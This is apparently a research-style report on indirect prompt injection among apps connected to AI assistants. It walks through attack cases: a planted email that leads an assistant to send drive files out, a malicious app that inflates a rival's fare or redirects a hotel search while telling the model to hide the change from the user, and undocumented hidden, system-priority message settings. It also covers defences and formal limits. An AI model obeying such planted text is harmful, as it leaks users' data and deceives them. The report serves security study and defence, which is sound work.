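# Indirect prompt injection among apps connected to an AI assistant: cross-app compromise and data theft

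## How an assistant uses apps, and how outside text becomes an instruction

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which an AI assistant takes in instructions from something it reads, such as an email or a web page, rather than from its user. An assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini combines a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text one fragment at a time, with ordinary software that lets the model act for its user through outside services. Vendors call these services plugins, connectors or extensions; this report uses "apps" for all of them. Once an assistant can search a mailbox, open files and send messages, a stranger who gets the model to read a few sentences may be able to use those abilities against the user.

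Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named the attack and gave the first systematic account of it. Most earlier work on the subject had assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues argued that feeding a model search results and documents blurs the line between data and instructions, and they showed Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, following text hidden from human visitors to a web page. They also sketched attacks on products that were only starting to appear, such as personal assistants that read email, which are now common. In one such attack, an email contains instructions that lead the assistant to look up private data and email it out.

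### One request, start to finish

A user who has connected an email app and a cloud drive to an assistant might type, "Email John the annual report from my cloud drive." *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this request to explain how an assistant works across two apps.

Before the user types anything, each app supplies a description of its tools, meaning the separate things it can do. The email app might have one tool that searches messages and another that sends them, and the drive might have one that finds files and another that fetches them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for how apps describe their tools and return results. It has spread fast. In its July 2026 release announcement, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, a figure that measures developers'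 activity rather than the number of users. Under the MCP specification, a tool definition has a name, a schema listing the inputs the tool accepts and, usually, a plain-language description.

The assistant's software copies these descriptions into the context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. The context also holds the vendor's standing instructions, the user's messages, and whatever the apps send back. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the definitions of 58 tools from five workplace services took up about 55,000 tokens (word fragments) before a conversation had started. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes a newer arrangement that saves space by having the model search a catalogue and load only the three to five definitions it needs, but the model still reads descriptions written by outside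 developers.

Users can pick an app by name. ChatGPT can also invoke an app because it is relevant to the conversation, even if the user never added it to the chat (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026, *Confused ChatGPT*). In this example, the task requires the report, John's address and a message. The model first outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. This call is a file search for "annual report".

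The model has no connection to the drive and can only output text. The software around it recognises the tool call, forwards it to the drive app under the user's permissions, and adds the answer to the context. Then the model runs again on the longer text. It outputs a second call to search the mailbox for John, and the software adds the messages that come back. A third call sends the email with the file attached. The email app confirms, and the model reads the confirmation and tells the user that John has his report.

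On every turn of this loop, the model processes the whole context and generates a little more text. Anthropic also offers a variant in which the model writes a short program to handle intermediate results, so that only the program's final output enters the context. This reduces the amount of outside text that reaches the model, but any outside text in the final output still reaches it.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the assistant show the user a call's inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. Neither is required, and developers can choose their assistant's interface.

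### The same request with a planted instruction

Suppose that a week earlier an outsider sent the user an email that mentions John and the annual report. The email also contains a planted instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant that reads it to find other files in the drive and send them to an outside address. Wu and colleagues describe this variant of the case, in which a malicious email directs the model to take sensitive documents from the cloud drive.

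The user types the same request as before, and the drive search again finds the report. The mailbox search for John returns several messages, including the outsider's email, which also matches the search. The email app has worked correctly, since it returned the messages that matched the model's call. The outsider's sentences are now in the model's context as part of a search result.

The next time the model runs, its context holds the user's request, the descriptions of tools that fetch files and send mail, and the sentences asking for other files. If the model outputs a tool call that serves those sentences, it has treated outside text as an instruction. The surrounding software receives a well-formed call for an app that the user connected, and carries it out. The drive receives an authorised request from its own customer. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break any code.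 Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority has tricked it into using that authority for them. The model may also finish the real task, so that John gets his report and the user has no reason to look further.

An approval prompt could stop the attack at this point if it shows the unfamiliar address and the user reads it. Some setups involve the user less. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes how, after a user asks ChatGPT to monitor a Slack channel, the conversation receives new messages as they arrive. The sender then controls when outside text enters the context. Researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim doesn't have to click, approve or open anything and only uses the assistant as usual.

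### Why the model does not keep data and commands apart

SQL injection is a similar weakness in older software, and it has largely been solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database its instructions and data separately, so it never treats the data as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that language models have no comparable protection. Inside an LLM, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". He concluded that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, and that they should treat the model as a deputy that is confusable by nature and limit what it can do.

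Assistant software does, however, mark every message in the context with a role, such as system (the vendor's or developer's instructions), user or tool. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy in which system text outranks user text, which outranks tool output. Reserved markers that nobody can produce by typing separate the messages. If an email contains an imitation of one, the software turns it into ordinary characters. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a neural network with only two layers could use these markers to look up the true source of any passage. Models nevertheless do not learn to rely on them.

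They attribute this to training, which does little to make a model check the marker. In normal conversations, user messages and tool output differ in wording and layout, so a model that guesses the source from those cues does almost as well as one that checks the marker. The difference appears only when somebody writes tool output that sounds like a user.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this guessing inside the models. They took passages of neutral web text, wrapped each passage in five role labels in turn, and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same under every label, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on the model. The researchers then took messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' words as tool output. Across four open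 models, the classifiers still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent and "tool" at most 20 percent, so the new label did not determine the role they detected.

In a further experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the words around it, over 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70 percent when it registered most strongly. This is a correlation, and the surrounding words could also have affected the model in other ways. A companion test, in which the attackers forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, comes closer to showing cause. Rewording the forgery while keeping its argument intact cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

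The four models in the classifier study were of modest size, but Edelman and colleagues tested the behaviour of large commercial ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each test, the assistant read something with one tool and then acted with another. The attacker's text, placed in the first tool's result, imitated a user's message in wording and layout. The attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the legitimate ones, so their content wasn't suspicious. All the models carried out the attacker's task more than 95 percent of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5 percent of the time.

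Two features of the set-up raise that figure. The attacker could insert any characters, whereas a real email app may filter some, and the tasks were harmless, so the test measured confusion about the source and not willingness to do damage. A run on AgentDojo, a public test environment with more plainly malicious tasks, addresses the second point. There, Edelman and colleagues found that models carried out actions requested in forged text 63 to 104 percent as often as they did when the real user requested them, depending on the model.

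Clumsier attempts mostly fail. In a smaller trial by Ye and colleagues, a plain fake user command on a web page succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on every model but one. They attribute this to models remembering known attacks. In their explanation, a model that has seen many requests for secret files in training learns to refuse them, whoever makes them, but a new phrasing can still work. A small training experiment by Edelman and colleagues supports this, since a model taught to ignore misleading wording was still vulnerable to misleading layout.

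None of this proves that a model could never learn to track its sources, and David C is more pessimistic on that point than the evidence supports. But models learn the instruction hierarchy in training and follow it only most of the time, so it is less reliable than a parameterised query, which always treats whatever the attacker types as data.

### Who writes the planted text

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first mostly described users attacking the product they were using. In this direct form, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, for instance to make a customer-service bot reveal its hidden prompt, and the developer bears most of the harm. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who has no access to the assistant. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve it for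 interview, which makes the recruiter, who is the user, the victim.

A role label does not always show who wrote the text. Greshake and colleagues describe a trick in which a website slips text into whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes it all into ChatGPT. The added text arrives in the user's own message and is correctly labeled "user", so even perfect tracking of roles would not reveal that an outsider wrote it.

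A connected app may itself be malicious, or it may be harmless but deliver malicious content. Wu and colleagues allow for both in their model of the attacker. The maker of a malicious app controls its description and everything it returns. In one of their examples, a ride-hailing app directs the model to inflate a competitor's fare whenever the user compares prices. A harmless app has an honest developer and code that does what it promises, but strangers can put text into the material it handles, as with the email app in the example.

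Malicious apps and malicious text that arrives through legitimate apps call for different precautions. An app store can inspect an app before listing it and remove it later, and users can decline to install apps from developers they do not know. But inspecting an email app cannot reveal what people will later write to its users. The Model Context Protocol specification requires app developers to sanitise what their tools return, but Wu and colleagues observe that natural language is much harder to sanitise than a defined programming interface. For example, "Please forward this to the accountant" is a legitimate sentence in an email, but an assistant could also read it as an instruction to follow.

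### Context and stored memory

"Memory" has two meanings in writing about assistants, sometimes within a single paper. One is the context, the text the model works from in the current conversation. A planted instruction that enters the context usually stays there for later turns, because the model rereads the earlier messages each time it runs. A new chat starts with a new context.

The other is stored memory, the facts, preferences and past chats that an assistant keeps and can use in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT keeps saved memories separate from the chat history, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

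Stored memory affects the model only when the assistant's software copies some of it back into the context, the text the model reads. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, the assistant may pass relevant memories to an app when it uses one, and may create new memories while using connected information, although some sources and app calls block this. A planted instruction saved to memory could therefore outlast the conversation in which it arrived.

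### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) sets out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI assistant. The assistant has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker can influence, such as an email, and it has a way to send data out, which security researchers call an exfiltration channel. If any one of these is missing, this kind of theft fails, because the attacker has no data to take, no way to instruct the assistant, or no way to get the data out.

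In the example, the drive holds the private data, incoming mail supplies the untrusted content, and the tool that sends mail can send the data out. The email app alone would have been enough, since a mailbox is also full of private data. Willison gives another case of a single app with all three, a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read public bug reports that anybody can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

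Usually, though, different apps supply the different conditions. For example, a file app might only read the user's own documents, a calendar app might accept invitations from anyone, and a messaging app might only send. No single one gives a thief everything needed, but an assistant connected to all three does, because the model reads all their results in one context and can call any of their tools. Adding an app can supply a missing condition but never removes one. MCP makes adding apps easy, and Willison complains that it encourages people to mix tools from different makers.

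Users are most likely to overlook the condition that data must have a way out. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request is enough, even one that only loads an image, and so is a link that the user clicks. A web search also sends data out, in its search terms, though it seems only to read. OpenAI states that information in a conversation may help formulate those terms, which is perhaps why some connected sources restrict outside web access.

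Willison found that when researchers reported thefts of this kind from finished products, vendors usually responded promptly by blocking the route the stolen data had taken. Users who combine apps themselves have no vendor to do this for the combination, because each maker is responsible only for its own app.

The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An assistant with no way to send data out can still follow a planted instruction to misreport what a document contains, or to delete the user's files if it has a tool for that. Greshake and colleagues had already listed false summaries as a threat in 2023, along with attacks that make the assistant useless to its owner.

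## Why apps that share a context can compromise each other

Users can apply the trifecta test to identify which combinations of apps put data at risk. Whether one app can reach another depends on the assistant's design, and researchers can work out much of this before anyone runs an attack.

Wu and colleagues start from a threat model, which states what an attacker can do, what the attacker wants, and which parts of the system they assume are trustworthy. The assistant they consider runs several apps in one context, as ChatGPT does, and keeps a memory of past exchanges. The attacker can put a malicious app in the app store, trick a user into installing one from elsewhere, or expose a harmless app to malicious content, for instance by emailing the user. The attacker may want to control other apps or the model, or to steal data from another app or from the assistant's memory, which here includes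 both the context and stored memory.

They assume that the model and the company hosting it are not malicious, but that planted instructions can mislead the model. They trust no app and no content that an app handles. Their design addresses a malicious email only if its instructions reach another app, such as the cloud drive, and does not try to prevent misuse of the email app alone. This gap matters because a mailbox alone can supply all three parts of the trifecta.

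To show that one app can control another's results, Wu and colleagues built two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride, and connected both to a test assistant with a shared context. Quick Ride's text told the model to add $10 to any fare from Metro Hail. When the user asked for the cheapest ride, Metro Hail returned its true fare, and the model added $10 before comparing fares. Quick Ride didn't need to contact Metro Hail or touch its software, because the model read its text alongside Metro Hail's answer. The attack didn't send private data anywhere, so the trifecta test would not have flagged it.

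### Harm without an attacker

Apps in a shared context can also interfere with each other by accident. Wu and colleagues connected a model to a fiction-writing app, whose description included an instruction to be imaginative, and a symptom-checking app, whose description included an instruction to be factual. When the user reported fatigue and persistent pain, the model's answer reflected both instructions, mixing a story about a mysterious entity called Fatigue with suggestions about stress and overwork.

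In another case, a user told a medical app about recent heart surgery, hypertension and asthma for an appointment. Later, the user asked a travel app for a flight to Paris. The travel app's description called for personal information without defining the term, and the model sent the app the user's medical history along with the booking.

Wu and colleagues wrote all these apps themselves and gave the fiction and symptom apps unusually forceful descriptions. The cases therefore show that such clashes can happen, but not whether ordinary apps clash often. The travel app's description invited the model to share any personal information it had already recorded. A developer who wanted to harvest medical histories could have used the same words as a careless one.

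### The model as confused deputy

In ChatGPT, only the model can call an app's tools, so one app cannot call another's. But every app can write text that the model reads. Wang and colleagues build their analysis on this difference in authority.

In one example, a user planning a trip to Tokyo has connected two apps, a malicious one that finds attractions and an honest one that books hotels. The user asks for viewpoints, and the attractions app returns a genuine list. It also adds text to the chat that falsely gives the user's real destination as Osaka. The text has no immediate effect, but it stays in the context. Some turns later, the user asks for a hotel. The model, which has the authority to call the hotel app, calls it with Osaka as the location. The hotel app receives a valid request from the assistant and returns hotels in Osaka. When Wang and colleagues ran tests with their own apps,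 this kind of manipulation worked on all six ChatGPT models they tried.

The model is the confused deputy here, and the hotel app is a victim. The app's developer is also a victim, because a user who gets the wrong city will probably blame the app or assume the model made something up.

Blocking one route into the context would not solve the problem. The attractions app used a function that ChatGPT offers to every app for posting messages into the chat, which legitimate apps use to ask the model for a summary or a follow-up. Without that function, an app would still add tool descriptions and results to the context, and the assistant needs both. Store review can also miss an attack, because an app can fetch the text it posts from its developer's server, and the developer can change that text after reviewers approve the app.

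### How phones and browsers keep programs apart

Older platforms also run programs written by strangers, but they isolate those programs from each other. Android gives each app its own user identity, and the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, stops apps from accessing each other's memory. To get another app's data, an app has to send a request through a channel the system controls, and the system checks the app's permissions before forwarding anything. Apple's iOS confines each app to a sandbox and limits communication to approved routes. Browsers stop a page on one site from reading another site's data, and Chrome now runs different sites in separate processes.

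In ChatGPT, each app's visible panel runs in a sandboxed frame inside the browser, so its code cannot freely read the rest of the page. But the text from all the apps goes into one context. Role markers may label a passage as tool output, yet no mechanism prevents the model from acting on one app's output when it calls another.

AI assistants that let in outside developers without first isolating their apps may mostly be repeating an old pattern. In Wu and colleagues' account, browsers began with access rules that proved inadequate and added process isolation later, while programs on traditional desktop systems ran with all the user's privileges. This history complicates Wang and colleagues' argument that ChatGPT, unlike every mature platform, let outside developers in without first doing the work of isolating apps.

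Apps also share a context because users want them to. Someone who asks an assistant to compare prices from a hotel app and a rewards app needs a model that can see both apps' answers. Phone apps mostly exchange data in fixed formats for purposes their developers planned, while an assistant is useful largely because it can combine apps whose developers never heard of each other.

### Why separate contexts may not be enough

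The obvious remedy is to give each app its own context, and Wang and colleagues sketch a design that does this. The main model summarises what the user wants and passes the summary to a separate context that contains only one app. The app can write only to that context, and a mediator inspects its result and decides whether it may enter the main conversation. The attractions app could no longer write directly into the text that the model reads when it books a hotel.

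Wang and colleagues argue that even this design would leak, because the mediator has to interpret the apps' answers. When one Android app sends a message to another, the kernel checks its sender, destination, request type and size. It doesn't need to interpret the contents, so they can't influence its decision. An app's answer to an assistant, however, is ordinary prose. A list of Osaka hotels might include a remark that the user prefers Osaka for future searches, which could be a helpful note or a planted instruction. Only another language model could judge which it is, and that model would have to read the text and may follow instructions in it. They compare this to a kernel that had to run a message to check it.

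*ACE* (2025) supports the concern with attacks on IsolateGPT, Wu and colleagues' isolated design. Malicious app output could disrupt or take over the component that carries out a plan, and malicious app descriptions could manipulate the component that makes the plan. Both components contain language models that read text from apps. Wu and colleagues knew of no foolproof automatic way to screen such text, so their design asks the user to approve free-text messages between apps. A person is harder to hijack than a model, but more likely to get bored and approve messages carelessly.

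### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Wang and colleagues cite in support a theorem from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). They take it to mean that if a model has a non-zero chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can elicit it, so no training can guarantee that a checker blocks every attack. However, the theorem requires more than a non-zero chance, and it concerns a different attacker.

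Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the badly behaved source and α is its initial weight, which training can make tiny. Every sentence in the prompt is evidence about which source is speaking. If the attacker writes sentences typical of P₋, the model's predictions shift towards P₋. The number β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart, and each such sentence typically multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by at least e^β. The theorem guarantees that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

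(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where ε is how close the attacker wants to get to fully bad behaviour. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer costs the attacker only a little more text. Take log(1/α) = 20 and β = 10, which lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. The odds of bad behaviour start at about one in 500 million. Each sentence multiplies them by about 22,000, so two sentences bring them level and a third makes bad behaviour nearly certain.

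In this basic version, the attacker writes the entire prompt. A mediator's context would also contain the platform's instructions and perhaps the user's request, and the app would control only its own result. A second theorem by Wolf and colleagues comes closer to this case by placing a fixed, well-behaved text before the attacker's. The attacker can still succeed, but the text needed grows in proportion to the length of the fixed text. They estimate that each trusted sentence requires roughly one and a half to three more sentences from the attacker. In their experiment with Llama 2, a standard aligning prompt delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence. Asking the model several times and keeping the best answer helps even less, since the extra text the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries.

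So partial control of the context does not by itself defeat the argument, but other features of a mediator might. The second theorem covers trusted text that comes before the attacker's, whereas a platform could also put instructions after it. A platform could also cap the length of an app's result, and Wolf and colleagues note that short prompts might serve as a guardrail. The mathematics assumes a source that behaves badly whatever the prompt contains, which their experiments approximated with a model fine-tuned to be disagreeable or anti-immigration. Nobody has shown that approving a poisoned hotel list is a behaviour of that kind. The attacker's text must also get past the mediator and then still steer the main model, while the theorem covers only one model at a time.

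In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) use a set-up that fits better. Their prompt has a trusted part and an untrusted part, and the attacker writes only the untrusted part. They prove that a model which processes both parts in the same way cannot guarantee that its decisions, such as tool calls, depend only on what the untrusted text means and not on irrelevant details of its encoding.

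One step concerns how well anyone could recover the source of a passage from the model's internal representation of it. With trusted and untrusted text equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical representations and 1 if they never overlap. Perfect recovery needs a TV of exactly 1. For single words that is impossible, because a word such as "please" enters the model as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. For the later stages of processing, where the model has taken the surrounding text into account, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one. The assumption fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured in current models. But if a network could learn to rely on role markers, as Edelman and colleagues argue, the overlap may be a fact about training and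 not a law.

Another step in the proof is harder to avoid. Training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same content in unlimited ways, so good behaviour in training cannot guarantee good behaviour on every input. This does not establish how often a well-trained model would fail, or whether an attacker could exploit those failures.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) reach a related result for filters that rewrite text before a model sees it. Under their conditions, a filter that responds smoothly to small changes and keeps the model useful must let some unsafe outputs through. They say that changing the architecture or giving up usefulness could avoid the problem.

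Wang and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, though the theorem they cite supports it less than they suggest. Nobody can currently guarantee that a language model will judge free text correctly, but that settles the question only if a language model has to do the judging.

### Results that cannot carry an instruction

An assistant could avoid the judgement by refusing free text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits an assistant into two models. A quarantined model reads outside content. Only a privileged model, which never reads that content, can choose actions. The quarantined model may send it only numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer fixed in advance.

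Ordinary software can enforce this by checking whether each value is an integer, which doesn't require understanding the content. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping example, the quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two integers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. A reviewer who plants an instruction can corrupt the quarantined model, but the worst result is two wrong integers. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, since an attacker might otherwise encode a message in a long series of numbers.

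Wang and colleagues' argument does not apply to typed results, because these restore the kind of check a kernel makes. In the ride-hailing case, if each app had a separate context and returned fares as plain numbers, Quick Ride could not tell the model to alter Metro Hail's price, but it could still lie about its own. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from their threat model, so a fake review score or a misleading line number in a bug report would get through.

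The choice of data types matters too. Wu and colleagues suggest that software might automatically validate dates, integers and web addresses. Web addresses are risky because even a well-formed one can carry stolen data to the attacker's server. Putting results into labelled fields is also not enough if one of the fields accepts a paragraph.

The larger drawback is that the assistant can no longer do some tasks. A quarantined model can summarise an email for the user to read, as long as the summary never reaches the privileged model. But if the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email from the accountant requests, the email's content has to influence the assistant's actions, and a handful of numbers and fixed choices will often convey too little of it.

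### Checking where text came from

David C, who drew the comparison with SQL injection, wants deterministic limits on a confusable model, meaning ordinary program rules that hold whatever the model outputs. One such rule, which he takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. He has little faith in filters for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always find new ones, and he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

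Two groups of researchers have since proved guarantees about the systems around models, which is compatible with his pessimism about the models themselves. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for AI agents, which are programs that let a model choose and carry out actions. Every value in the language has a label recording whether it is secret and whether it is untrusted. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits the label, and so does everything the model writes after reading one. The program checks the labels before a sensitive action. For example, it can refuse to send an email whose contents depend on a secret, and it doesn't need to read the email to do so.

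They gave a machine-checked proof that secrets cannot influence public results in any program written in the language, apart from what an observer might learn from whether the program finishes. The proof also covers programs that the model writes at run time. This answers Wang and colleagues' objection, because the checker examines where text came from and does not follow instructions in it.

Such labels are easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL, an earlier design that tracks data in a similar way. Suppose a program sets a variable to "not rich" only when an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step and CaMeL leaves the variable labelled public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is not low. Real tasks also need exceptions, because an assistant that could never act on outside text would be of little use. Garby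 and colleagues' language requires the programmer to write out each exception so that an auditor can find it, but somebody still has to decide which exceptions are safe.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes the strongest claim that design can provide security guarantees. Dongol's agent plans from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted, and a separate monitor allows or denies each tool call. He compares the agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys planted instructions. The agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can use it to distinguish two possible values of the user's data, some attacker could also distinguish them using the twin. This definition allows disclosures the user wanted. For example, if Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who obtains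 it by injection gains nothing they couldn't have gotten through an honest request.

In one of Dongol's examples, an assistant looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email contains a planted instruction to load a web address that includes the account number. Dongol's remedy, which he calls a fence, is for the monitor to permanently withdraw every tool that a planted instruction could use when the assistant first reads untrusted text. He proves that this makes any plan relatively secure even if the attacker decides which passages the model follows and when, provided that each planted instruction produces a single call and that the timing doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. The guarantee covers the content and order of the messages an attacker sees, but not what their timing might reveal.

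The fence has to be in place before the assistant first reads untrusted content. If it goes up after the assistant reads the email but before it looks up the account, anything the assistant remembers from earlier is still exposed. A fence can also block legitimate tasks. In the earlier request to email John a report, searching the mailbox for his address would remove the assistant's ability to send it.

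Requiring user approval can let an assistant keep sending messages, but the protection depends on what the user approves. If Alice approves the next use of the email tool, a planted instruction can use that approval to send something else. If she approves the exact message, only that message can go out. An attacker who can time the messages might still learn whether a secret matches the approved text, but this is a far smaller leak.

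Dongol's proof covers only part of the app problem. It excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, like the assistant in the John example. It also excludes malicious tool descriptions and tools whose answers depend on what the assistant asks them, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. Because the proof covers only data leaks, it doesn't apply to Quick Ride's $10 surcharge or a hotel search redirected to Osaka. Data theft, one of the two goals in Wu and colleagues' threat model, now has a partial mathematical answer, but the other goal, one app's control over another, has none.

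### What a design cannot reveal

None of this analysis measures how often attacks succeed. Dongol's proofs assume a model that does whatever the attacker chooses, which is appropriate for proving a guarantee but doesn't describe actual products well. Wolf and colleagues prove that harmful prompts exist under their conditions, but they don't estimate how many attackers would find one that works against a particular assistant. Wu and colleagues' ride-hailing case shows that a model can add $10 to a rival's fare, but a single demonstration cannot show how often it would.

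Wang and colleagues confirmed that structured data returned by an app reaches the model in ChatGPT, so the design allows an attack through that data. They tried several versions of such an attack on GPT-5.5 Thinking, and the model resisted them all. An analyst who knew only the design could not have predicted this, because the resistance came from training. It does not guarantee that the model will resist the next version of the attack.

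## Demonstrations in which one app steers another

Researchers have shown one app steering another since ChatGPT's first apps, which OpenAI called plugins. In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page read through one plugin could make ChatGPT fetch the user's email through another. OpenAI later retired plugins and launched ChatGPT Apps in October 2025. Plugins could only exchange data with outside services, but the new apps can also show interactive panels in the chat and post messages there. In experiments published in June 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether a malicious app could use these abilities to make ChatGPT act against another app.

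### A sightseeing app and a hotel app

The researchers wrote both apps in the Tokyo example, the malicious attractions finder and the benign hotel-booking app. To keep the hotel app as simple as possible, they gave it a single tool whose first input is a location, and they read that input to tell whether the attack had worked. They connected both apps to ChatGPT in their own accounts and tested the six models available in May 2026: o3, two versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking. For each model and each form of the attack, they ran several chats, each with a fresh context.

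In the conditional form, the planted instruction takes effect when the user asks for a hotel, and the model then searches Osaka instead of Tokyo. Because the model replies to messages that apps post, it might have mentioned the change of plan in its reply. The message carrying the instruction therefore also directs the model to reply with only a cheerful sign-off, so the user sees only a list of viewpoints and the sign-off.

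In the imperative form, the posted message tells the model to call the hotel app immediately, with inputs the attacker has chosen. The attack succeeds if the hotel app runs even though the user never asked about hotels. An unrequested hotel search is harmless and fairly easy to notice, but if the attack targeted an app that could confirm bookings or send messages, the user might notice only after the action had gone through. Wang and colleagues consider the conditional form more reliable because the model is already about to call the hotel app and the attack only has to change the city, while the imperative form has to make the model start a call the user didn't ask for.

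Both forms worked on all six models, but GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording. With the other five, ChatGPT put the app's message into the context as tool output, the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy. With GPT-5.2 Thinking, it gave the message the rank of user text, so the researchers rewrote the planted instruction in the first person, as if the user were correcting the destination, and the model followed it. Edelman and colleagues had shown that models misidentify who wrote a passage even when its label is right. Here the platform mislabeled the message, so even a model that followed labels perfectly would have obeyed the attacker.

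When one app tried to call the other's tool directly, without going through the model, ChatGPT returned an error every time.

### Which routes into the context worked

Wang and colleagues tried ten ways of getting an app's text to GPT-5.5 Thinking, the newest of the six, and three distinct routes changed what the model did. The first was the posted message. The second was an undocumented function that places a quoted passage above the user's text box. Nothing happens until the user presses send, but the preview cuts long passages short, so the user may send words that never appeared on the screen. The third was the tool description, which the model reads whenever it decides how to use the app.

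The other attempts failed at different points. The model resisted the instructions in structured data. When a tool had a panel, ChatGPT's software removed the tool's plain-text results before the model could read them. Data that a panel saved for its own use stayed with the panel. When a panel called one of its own app's tools, the text left the browser, but the researchers found no evidence that it entered the model's context.

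They attribute several of these failures to the model's safety training, but their evidence supports this only for the structured data, which did reach the model. The difference matters to an attacker because software that deletes a piece of text will delete it on every attempt.

These results also weaken their argument that attackers could use tool results just as well if the message function were removed. On the newest model, attacks through tool results failed. Without the message function, an attacker would have to use the quoted passage, which needs the user's help, or the tool description, which a store reviewer can at least read in advance.

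The message function also accepts settings that OpenAI's developer documentation does not mention. One gives the text system priority, above anything the user writes, and another hides it from the visible chat. Wang and colleagues found the settings in the code that ChatGPT sends to the browser and saw them being sent to OpenAI's servers. They also report that the model treated high-priority text differently in side-by-side trials, but they give no figures. The attacks on the six models did not depend on these settings. Wang and colleagues recommend that OpenAI disable the settings for outside developers, who would lose no documented features.

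### How far the ChatGPT result goes

The published results are a tick for each model and form of the attack. Wang and colleagues do not say how many chats they ran or how often the attack failed, so a tick could mean that it works every time or only occasionally. Without success rates, nobody can check their view that the conditional form is more reliable, or tell whether newer models resist the attack better than older ones.

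The hotel app was also an easy target, with one tool and no checks of its own. The tests measured what the model sent to the app, not whether a user would have booked the wrong hotel. A real user might well notice Osaka in the search results. The malicious app never had to pass OpenAI's store review. The researchers suggested that an attacker could evade the review by changing the text after approval, but they did not test this. They could study only the code that runs in the browser, so OpenAI may have protections on its servers that they did not see.

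They think the same route also allows four attacks they did not demonstrate: stealing data through a summary, planting a false preference in stored memory, showing fake messages from the platform, and stopping the model from using a competitor's app. The experiments show that one app can change another's inputs and trigger its tools, which is serious, but none of them involved stealing private data.

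Wang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI on March 9, 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report but ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, because the programme treated prompt injection as a behaviour of the model and not as a fault in the platform. In May 2026 the message function and its undocumented settings were still open to every connected app. The researchers point out that the programme had categories for data theft and for problems with the model's training, but none for one app interfering with another. OpenAI's ruling makes some sense for the basic attack, which depends on the model treating a false statement as true, but less for the settings, which a company can stop accepting without retraining anything.

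### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

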